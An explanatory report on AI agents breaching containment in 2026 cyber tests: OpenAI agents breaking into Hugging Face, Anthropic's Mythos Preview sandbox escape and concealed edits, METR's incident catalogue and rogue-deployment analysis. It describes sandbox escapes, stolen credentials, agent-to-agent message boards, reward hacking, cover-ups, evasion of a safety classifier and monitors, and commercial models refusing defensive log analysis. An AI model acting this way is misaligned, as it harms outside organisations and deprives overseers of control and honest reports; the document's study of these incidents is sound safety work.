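# Containment failures published by AI laboratories and their use in safety assessments

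## How AI agents are tested for dangerous abilities, and what counts as a containment failure

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, computer hacking among them. Between 16 July and 9 September 2026 a run of disclosures showed that AI agents under test had reached real computer systems, belonging to people and organisations with no part in the tests. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Most of the disclosures came from the organisations that ran the tests: OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind the GPT and Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The main ones, in order:

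- 16 July: Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system. The announcement was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, under test at the time.
- 27 July: Hugging Face published a forensic timeline of the break-in, a date recorded in IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology.
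- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- 4 August: AISI described unsanctioned actions by agents in one of its own tests, meaning actions that it had neither asked for nor authorised, in its *Incident Report* (2026). The same day OpenAI (2026) gave its account of that test and of another by an outside firm.
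- 26 August: OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An outside investigation appeared alongside it, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.
- 31 August: Anthropic listed changes to its security and training, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
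- 9 September: Anthropic revised its July explanation and added a fourth incident.

### How a cyber test works

Each of these incidents began in a cyber capability test, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The model only produces text. A program called the harness runs the commands the model writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next step. This loop can last many hours, and Anthropic reports that the runs behind its incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

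The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. OpenAI's technical report described a service that gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command shell and Python, and controlled the container's network connection separately. Complete isolation can keep an agent from getting software it needs, so OpenAI let agents install packages through Artifactory, a program on its own servers that fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. In the Anthropic tests that went wrong, the company had intended the agents to have no internet connection.

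Many of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks. As Anthropic describes it, the model receives a fictional scenario and learns that a piece of secret data, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it finds. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that mimic real ones, and in the test behind its August report the agents had to compromise three connected environments to reach the final flag. ExploitGym, the benchmark in OpenAI's case, has 898 narrower problems. The agent starts from an input that triggers a fault in a program and must develop it into a working attack, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field.

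A scorer then checks the result. An agent is very unlikely to guess a flag, so having one counts as proof that the attack worked. But an agent can also get the flag without the attack, for instance by finding the answer online. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. ExploitGym's public scorer guards against this by checking both the flag and whether the agent exploited the intended weakness. OpenAI wrote in August that its in-house version did not check how the agent got the flag.

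The tasks are also very hard. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and some may have no known solution. Unsolved problems keep the benchmark useful for measuring later models, but a persistent agent with a large amount of computing time may have no legitimate way to complete them.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers release a model with several layers of protection, and cyber testers remove some of them. With every layer in place, a failed attack could mean that the model lacks the skill or that a filter stopped it. Testers want to know the most the model can do, because the developer uses that result to decide how strong the released version's safeguards must be. Anthropic calls running such evaluations without cyber safeguards "standard", and AISI describes its own configuration as common practice.

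"Safeguards off" covers different set-ups. The mildest disables the cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous hacking activity by a deployed model, and leaves the model itself unchanged. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, using the access that developers grant it as a trusted testing partner. In its own tests, Anthropic left out both the classifiers and the monitoring that accompany a public model, but kept the model's safety training.

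OpenAI used models with "reduced cyber refusals", which refuse fewer hacking requests, and ran them without the classifiers, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and automatic review of actions that its public products have. The most extreme case is a "helpful-only" model, which has no safety training. Anthropic sometimes uses such models in testing, but did not use them in the runs that led to its July disclosure.

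Once the filters are removed, only the model's training and the test environment are left to prevent harm. Anthropic wrote that running without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Siddik likewise concludes from the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures that the environment is part of the security boundary, and that a benchmark score does not measure how well that boundary holds.

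The missing safeguards seem to explain only part of why AISI's agents attacked real targets. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no classifiers. A classifier blocks what a model attempts, so its absence explains why an attack could proceed but not why the agent attempted it. Other missing layers do seem to affect whether a model attempts an attack. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and reported that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt. This result comes from the developer's own test on a single benchmark, and a ratio alone does not show how often the behaviour still occurs.

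### Three kinds of containment failure

A containment failure is an event in which an agent under test affects systems or people outside the bounds its operators intended. The term is broader than "escape", because an agent can cross those bounds in three ways:

- It breaks out. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and obtained one by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in the package server.
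- It uses a path that someone left open by mistake. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, while a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing firm, left the connection live. OpenAI models reached the internet through a misconfiguration at Irregular too.
- It misuses access that its operators gave it on purpose. AISI had opened the internet to its agents deliberately, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox.

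Different kinds of incident are evidence of different things. A break-out shows skill and a readiness to defeat a technical control. Using an open path takes much less skill, and Anthropic's models got into real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The false statement in the prompt also makes it hard to tell what the models thought their targets were. Where the operators granted access on purpose, what an incident shows depends heavily on how clearly they set the limits. OpenAI says AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

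News coverage tended to blur these distinctions. Constantin (2026), in *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, counted at least four cases in a month and described the agents in AISI's test as "breaking out", although AISI had stated that no sandbox escape occurred. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on the incidents, criticizes the phrase "escaped virtual containment" because it merges several distinct boundary failures.

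One incident can also involve more than one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents first misused access they had been granted, using credentials from OpenAI to leave messages for each other on the package server. Only later did they succeed in exploiting flaws to get out. IST found three enabling conditions in every case it examined: some classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the runs in real time, and some pathway to the internet existed.

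### System cards, incident reports and risk reports

Developers and testers report such events in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the model's tests and observed behaviour. An incident report covers one event or a group of related events, like the AISI and OpenAI reports of August. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much severe risk its models pose, and it ends with a risk rating. Outside evaluators write similar reports. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder.

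System cards depend on what testers thought to look for before release. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. Incident reports describe a known event, but often appear before anyone understands it. AISI published a week after its security alarm, and Anthropic a week after beginning its search. Within six weeks, Anthropic had withdrawn its claim that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. In July, Siddik had marked the factual claims in the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures as preliminary unless independently corroborated, because the organisations involved had written them.

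### Capability and propensity

The tests were built to measure capability, but they revealed propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a stricter definition of capability from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

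Cyber capability tests measure what a model can do if it tries, so testers do what they can to make it try. They instruct it to attack, remove the filters, and supply tools and time. Propensity concerns whether the model would try at all, and against whom, which testers take for granted in this set-up. A test that works well for capability therefore removes many of the ordinary conditions under which one would want to observe propensity.

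Capability and propensity also need different amounts of evidence. One real success is enough to show that a model can do something, but propensity is a rate, which depends on which actions and runs are counted. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The almost 2,000-fold difference is not a measure of relative danger, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action in runs of a single evaluation with the internet open, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations across every run in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI's runs were also not independent of one another, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. AISI said that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

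Better measures of propensity are at an early stage. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes the field's focus on capabilities to the lack of a simple formal model for propensities, and builds one by extending item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing. In the basic version of that theory, the chance of success on a task is $P = 1/(1 + e^{-(\theta - b)})$, where $\theta$ is the subject's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty, so more ability always helps. A tendency such as risk aversion can be too weak or too strong for a task, so the extended model gives each task a lower and an upper bound, $b_l$ and $b_u$, instead of a single difficulty. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses this model with a scale from −3 to +3. Its first four traits were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism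 (giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about), none of which is close to a willingness to attack a stranger's server.

AISI's follow-up study comes much closer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could try to solve a cybersecurity challenge by planting malicious code in software belonging to people unrelated to the exercise. AISI ran eight recent models through the scenarios with cyber classifiers turned off.

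Simulation protects outsiders, but if a model notices the simulation, its attack on a simulated stranger is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real one. Capability tests mostly avoid this problem, because capturing a flag in a simulated network still demonstrates skill. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, noticed the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues excluded it from another part of their study, which replayed the July incident. They nevertheless recommend treating attacks on simulated strangers as important evidence of alignment failures, partly because Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated in July when they were real people.

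## Disclosures before July 2026: the Claude Mythos Preview system card and METR's 44 incidents

Developers had been publishing accounts of agents overstepping their bounds for almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in. The best-known early case, from September 2024, involved o1-preview, a model that could solve only a few per cent of professional-level hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a version without the final safety training was attempting a capture-the-flag task whose target machine had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found the control interface for the test host's containers, which a misconfiguration had left reachable. It briefly tried to repair the target, then started a new copy with a command that printed the flag.

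OpenAI called this "benign" troubleshooting and wrote that its infrastructure had never relied on that boundary for security. The company also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning the tendency of agents to gather resources and access because these help with almost any goal. It still rated the model's cybersecurity risk Low, but that rating concerned hacking skill. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), an outside paper, took the episode more seriously and described the model as having "essentially escaped its testing environment", though on an isolated network.

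A case from December 2025 looks more like the events of the following summer. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME model, describes a burst of violations that a cloud firewall flagged coming from the company's training servers, including probes of internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first took it for a misconfiguration or an intruder. They then matched the firewall's timestamps to their training records and found that the model's own tool calls had produced the traffic. None of the model's tasks required this activity, and in one instance the agent had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address.

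Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment, which tests for misaligned behaviour, in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In February 2026 Anthropic reported "overly agentic behavior" by Claude Opus 4.6 when operating a computer. The American Bazaar cited examples such as emails the model sent without approval and its use of an access token that was not its own. Anthropic concluded that none of this affected its deployment assessment.

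### The escape that Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, gave such behaviour far more prominence. Its alignment chapter opens with a list of actions Anthropic calls "reckless", meaning that the model appeared to ignore explicit or common-sense safety constraints.

The most widely reported incident occurred during a behavioural test in which an early version of the model was working in a secured sandbox. Another AI model, playing the user, told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The sandbox was supposed to reach only a few predetermined services. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, then emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park at the time. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* identifies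 the researcher as Sam Bowman, who works on safety at the company.

Up to that point the model had done what it was told. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Anthropic read this as an attempt to show off its success. The AI Incident Database named its entry, *Incident 1613*, after the posting rather than the escape.

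Anthropic did not count the episode as a full escape from containment, because the model did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model) or any internal system. The sandbox was separate from the better-protected machines that ran the model and held its weights.

An escape on request shows skill but is weak evidence of whether a model would break out unprompted. A less famous finding in the card is more direct evidence. Anthropic's automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training found that it sometimes got round network restrictions on its own initiative, to download data that would shortcut its task. It used the same technique as in the requested escape. The model attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, which would be tens of unrequested break-outs in a sample of that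 size. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task.

External testers found that an early version was highly capable of escaping a sandbox through known flaws or misconfigurations, but it failed to find any new flaw in a properly configured and patched sandbox. Three months later, OpenAI's agents escaped through a new flaw.

### Reckless acts in everyday use

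Most of the other incidents did not come from tests at all. Anthropic's staff were using early versions of the model for their daily work, and the company counted "a few dozen significant incidents" there. These versions predated some of the training that later proved most effective against such behaviour. Among the examples:

- The model posted an internal user's code-related material on a public page, against that user's intent.
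- A researcher asked it to end one evaluation. It shut down every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- It searched the memory of running programs for credentials, and obtained some for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API that staff had deliberately kept from it.
- Having found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, it made sure that the changes would not show in the project's history.
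- It came across the answer to a task in database records that it was not supposed to read. It submitted the figure, and widened its stated margin of error so that the answer would not look suspicious.

The last two are cover-ups. Anthropic found that internal patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model hid what it had done, and took this to mean that these versions were aware of their deception. The evidence was more equivocal in another episode, in which a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script and the model planned a way around the block. Patterns linked to evasion and policy violation were active there too, but a second technique, which translates internal activity into sentences, produced text describing the model as regarding its workaround as legitimate.

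Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model had been trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. It also used a method called resampling to look for the source of the behaviour. It cut flagged transcripts off just before the bad action, then had both the finished model and its pretrained predecessor, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and overreached more often than the pretrained one, but concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. In some cases Anthropic found training data that had reinforced closely related behaviour. The comparison is rough, because a transcript already heading towards misconduct may lead any model to continue it, but it suggests that part of the problem came from the training that followed pretraining.

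### The risk rating and the restricted release

In one passage, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, and the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". It explained how both could be true by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. Similarly, a more capable model gets more autonomy and less supervision, and its rare failures do more damage.

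Anthropic formally rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but higher than for previous models", and argued for this rating at length in a companion document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The rating concerns catastrophe, in particular whether an AI system with access to sensitive assets could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global disaster, so it can be "very low" despite a few dozen leaks and workarounds. Anthropic still wrote that keeping risks low could become a major challenge, and that it found the industry's path towards superhuman systems "alarming".

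The reason Anthropic gave for withholding the model from general release was its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, rather than the escape. Attackers could have used that ability as readily as defenders. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners that maintain important software infrastructure, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework under which it manages catastrophic risk, did not require it to limit the release. Because of the model's reckless acts, Anthropic also urged the partners not to use it where such an act could cause harm that would be hard to reverse.

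Press and policy attention therefore went mainly to misuse. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, published the same month, urged policymakers to also consider what a capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced constraints. The tests that went wrong in July involved broadly similar conditions.

### How METR collected and graded 44 incidents

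On 19 May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which is broader than a system card, a developer's account of its own model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

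For the report METR compiled a catalogue of cases in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. As of June, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44, from these sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests of the models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (13 on Mythos Preview, 7 on Opus 4.7, 1 on Opus 4.6) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
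| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. For the public cases, it had an AI agent search published documents and kept those described in enough detail. For the 18 from its own tests, its staff did a quick review and picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating.

Nearly half the incidents come from one company's system cards, and none of the public ones come from Google or Meta. These counts are not a ranking of the companies' models, because a collection made this way depends as much on which companies publish incidents as on which models misbehave.

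METR graded each incident on two axes. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or taking resources it was not meant to have. Deception measures the steps it took to avoid detection. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. They range from conduct within the task's bounds to resistance to an active human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier, including seven from its own system card.

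Twenty-five of the 44 incidents combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the incidents involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing the evidence from its logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. These findings are less reassuring than they sound, because an agent that had successfully erased its traces would have left nothing to catalogue.

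### Rogue deployments and what companies could hold back

METR used the incidents to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps working on its own without anyone's permission or knowledge. It considered means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. In a later summary, *Progress Report* (2026), METR specified that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected that safety margin to shrink within months.

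Motive is the weakest part of the argument. METR found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it, but it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The agents in these incidents broke rules for the sake of a task, so they would start a rogue deployment only if a task seemed to call for one or if they had a different kind of motive.

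To gather evidence on opportunity, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models reason in text on hard problems, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to do the same thing.

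The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they kept considerable control over its contents. A company could withdraw silently until it had approved any of its non-public information for publication, so readers cannot tell whether another developer took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR promised to flag this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR said this was because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

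### Rates, missed cases and harm to outsiders

Neither publication shows how often agents behave this way in general. There is no total from which to calculate a rate for METR's 44 incidents. Anthropic's monitoring flagged attempts to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of the model's completions in internal use, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. These figures include only what an automated monitor noticed in one company's mix of work. Anthropic warned that cover-ups might be more frequent where the opportunity was more obvious.

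Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for Mythos Preview, which the model had to pass before staff could use it widely. About a dozen sets of checks ran in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February. The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only after that date. Anthropic explained that such behaviour was rare and tended to occur in very long runs, which were hard to reproduce in its automated tests, and that the one-day limit had encouraged a focus on blatant failures. METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to catch or had not reported.

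Neither publication dealt much with harm to third parties. The harm in Anthropic's examples fell mostly on Anthropic itself and involved its credentials, evaluations and internal material. METR's two axes measured how far an agent had strayed and how well it had hidden this, but not who was harmed, so harm to the owner of a hacked server would not have raised an incident's score. Both organisations also drew their evidence from developers' transcripts, monitoring systems and test results. A break-in also leaves traces on the victim's machines, and in July Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI did.

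## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Two months before they broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes and getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI traced this history in its technical report of 26 August, using the agents' stored commands and chains of thought. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in using its own logs and records it recovered from a machine the agents had used as a base.

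### Notes on the package server, May and June

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a talk that OpenAI gave in August. According to the summary, OpenAI started training an experimental model on 7 May that it did not plan to release. The next day, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept trying for a long time. It attacked the package server, one of the few services it could reach, to try to get online. The attack failed, but the agent saved a file on the server in the process.

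On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes while exploring the server and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. At first they didn't need to hack anything to use it, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login.

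By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package server, partly thanks to information on the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated workload found six Hugging Face user tokens that had leaked online. They used these tokens, which work like passwords, to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program there. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, which also began with agents using strangers' leaked credentials on Hugging Face.

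OpenAI acknowledged in its August summary that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and had also seen instances of forbidden internet access. Agents still kept posting until July. On 11 June OpenAI began training another experimental model, which Willison described as "highly persistent", and which could read the messages earlier models had left.

### The warnings of 27 June and 5 July

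On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, gained administrator rights on the package server, and one of them created a lasting account. The next day a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on a network. The responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

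The agents kept control of the server for another week. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity caused an outage. Responders investigating on 5 July found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and add-ons that could run commands, which together amounted to an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, the software's maker. As a side effect, the rebuild wiped the message board.

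OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. On-call staff had identified the board eight days before the July investigation, and another team had seen it in May, but the people deciding whether to restart did not have all of this information. They treated the compromise mainly as a software flaw, repaired it, and then gave the same tasks to agents with the same tendencies.

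OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary OpenAI published the same day says "should have". Almost everything on the public record about how these warnings were handled comes from OpenAI itself. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's investigation process. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI brought in, helped validate what the models had done, which is a separate question from why staff let a run continue.

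### From the restart to the break-in, 7 to 13 July

The rebuilt server kept the agents offline for about a day after testing resumed. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July they had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board by a different method. They were more organised this time, sorting messages by type, addressing them to particular agents, sharing tools and working out what to do when their actions conflicted. Some called themselves a "swarm" or "collective".

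The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, which could reach the internet for them. They then used leaked user credentials and flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets to run their own code on its servers, where they collected more powerful credentials.

On 9 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face, one that was looking for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. The application ran a related benchmark called CyberGym, and the agent searched it for an earlier run that had already solved its task. It found nothing useful but took control of the application, which became a base for later attacks. On 10 July another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board for the others.

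Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent extracted some of a Hugging Face production server's secrets. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's production servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. The unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, did most of the work. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data.

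Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The company judged that a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, according to extracts posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were hard to defend against because they tried so many paths, and the successful one was hidden among thousands of failures.

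The agents also showed some restraint. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that they sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that simulates the command without carrying it out (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, also suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking and was only completing a task.

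Chains of thought that OpenAI released in August rule this out for at least some of the agents. One wrote that they were attacking a third party with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Another waited to run code on Hugging Face's system until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A few refused to join in, and some took destructive action themselves to stop a transfer of private data. One of the agents that left called the activity on the board "clearly unethical".

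### What the agents reached

OpenAI's findings on the extent of the access at Hugging Face include:

- The agents ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets, and gained full control of at least one underlying machine.
- They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging, private network, code repositories and cloud accounts.
- They downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to a private source repository, but it never became part of a release.
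- They took private benchmark material, including a 731 MB CyberGym file.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and hosted applications on its platform, and verified that its published software was clean. The only customer content the agents had accessed was in five datasets, but they had also read some operational records tied to search queries. Hugging Face first said the five datasets held ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions. By 3 August, when *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the company's summary, it said more cautiously that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to those challenges.

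Agents copied some of the private data they accessed into public Hugging Face repositories so that other agents could retrieve it. In one case, they encrypted a private benchmark archive and split it into five parts before copying it. In another, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent put rows from a private dataset directly into a public one.

OpenAI reported no effect on its own customer data or on the functioning and availability of its products. In its late July update, it said the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. The agents also took over a Modal customer's application, but did not compromise Modal's platform. Hugging Face revised its timeline on 29 July to clarify this.

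### The attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the link to Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security signals, and shut the agents out. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then it had reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know who was behind it. The agents seemed to be running in a harness built for security research. The model could have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

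During Hugging Face's investigation, safeguards in commercial models caused them to refuse to analyse the attack records, which contained real attack code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines. Forlini later reported that the refusals came from Anthropic's Opus and Fable models.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It learned of its own role only after agents also attacked OpenAI's systems.

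In the lead-up to that attack, an agent had been trying since 9 July to replace trusted test software in the package server's cache with its own version, to gain control of the machine it was supposed to hack. It managed to make the substitution, but OpenAI found no sign that anything ran the substitute. On 13 July, agents compromised the rebuilt package server and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found the stolen key material in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI disclosed that this model belonged to the same family as Astra, its next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

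Agents took full control of a research cluster that day. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and set up connections that may have exposed part of the internal research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI classed these actions as a separate incident that did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

Monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read the secrets and took over the cluster. At 17:34, one agent captured a flag the intended way, by developing a working exploit.

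On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that had served as the message board. They also found credentials for Hugging Face among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own incident response. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. A week after the intrusion had ended, the two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. None of its monitoring had alerted the company to the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening.

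### How OpenAI explains the behaviour

OpenAI attributes the incident to several tendencies that its training had encouraged, combined with tasks that the agents could not solve. The first is reward hacking. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent exploited a weakness to reach the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. In its chain of thought, it had briefly wondered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

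In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a specified timestamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. After searching its environment broadly, the agent found that its browser had unrestricted privileges and used them to change the time. This also earned a reward. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so both episodes taught the model to probe its environment when the normal tools fail.

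OpenAI searched past training records and found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common during part of one run that contributed to Internal Model 1. This fits the explanation that rewards reinforced the probing but does not establish it, because a model also becomes more capable during training and so finds more openings. OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without those rewards, and wrote in its summary only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

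Communication between agents seems to have developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to settings without the tool. Unauthorised messages stayed about equally common over the training run it examined, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, increased sharply. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been in training while the first board and its route to the internet were open. OpenAI had left both in place, which made a containment failure part of the training environment.

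OpenAI had trained Internal Model 1 to keep going on difficult work, and in these tests allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned more were more likely to find and use the message board.

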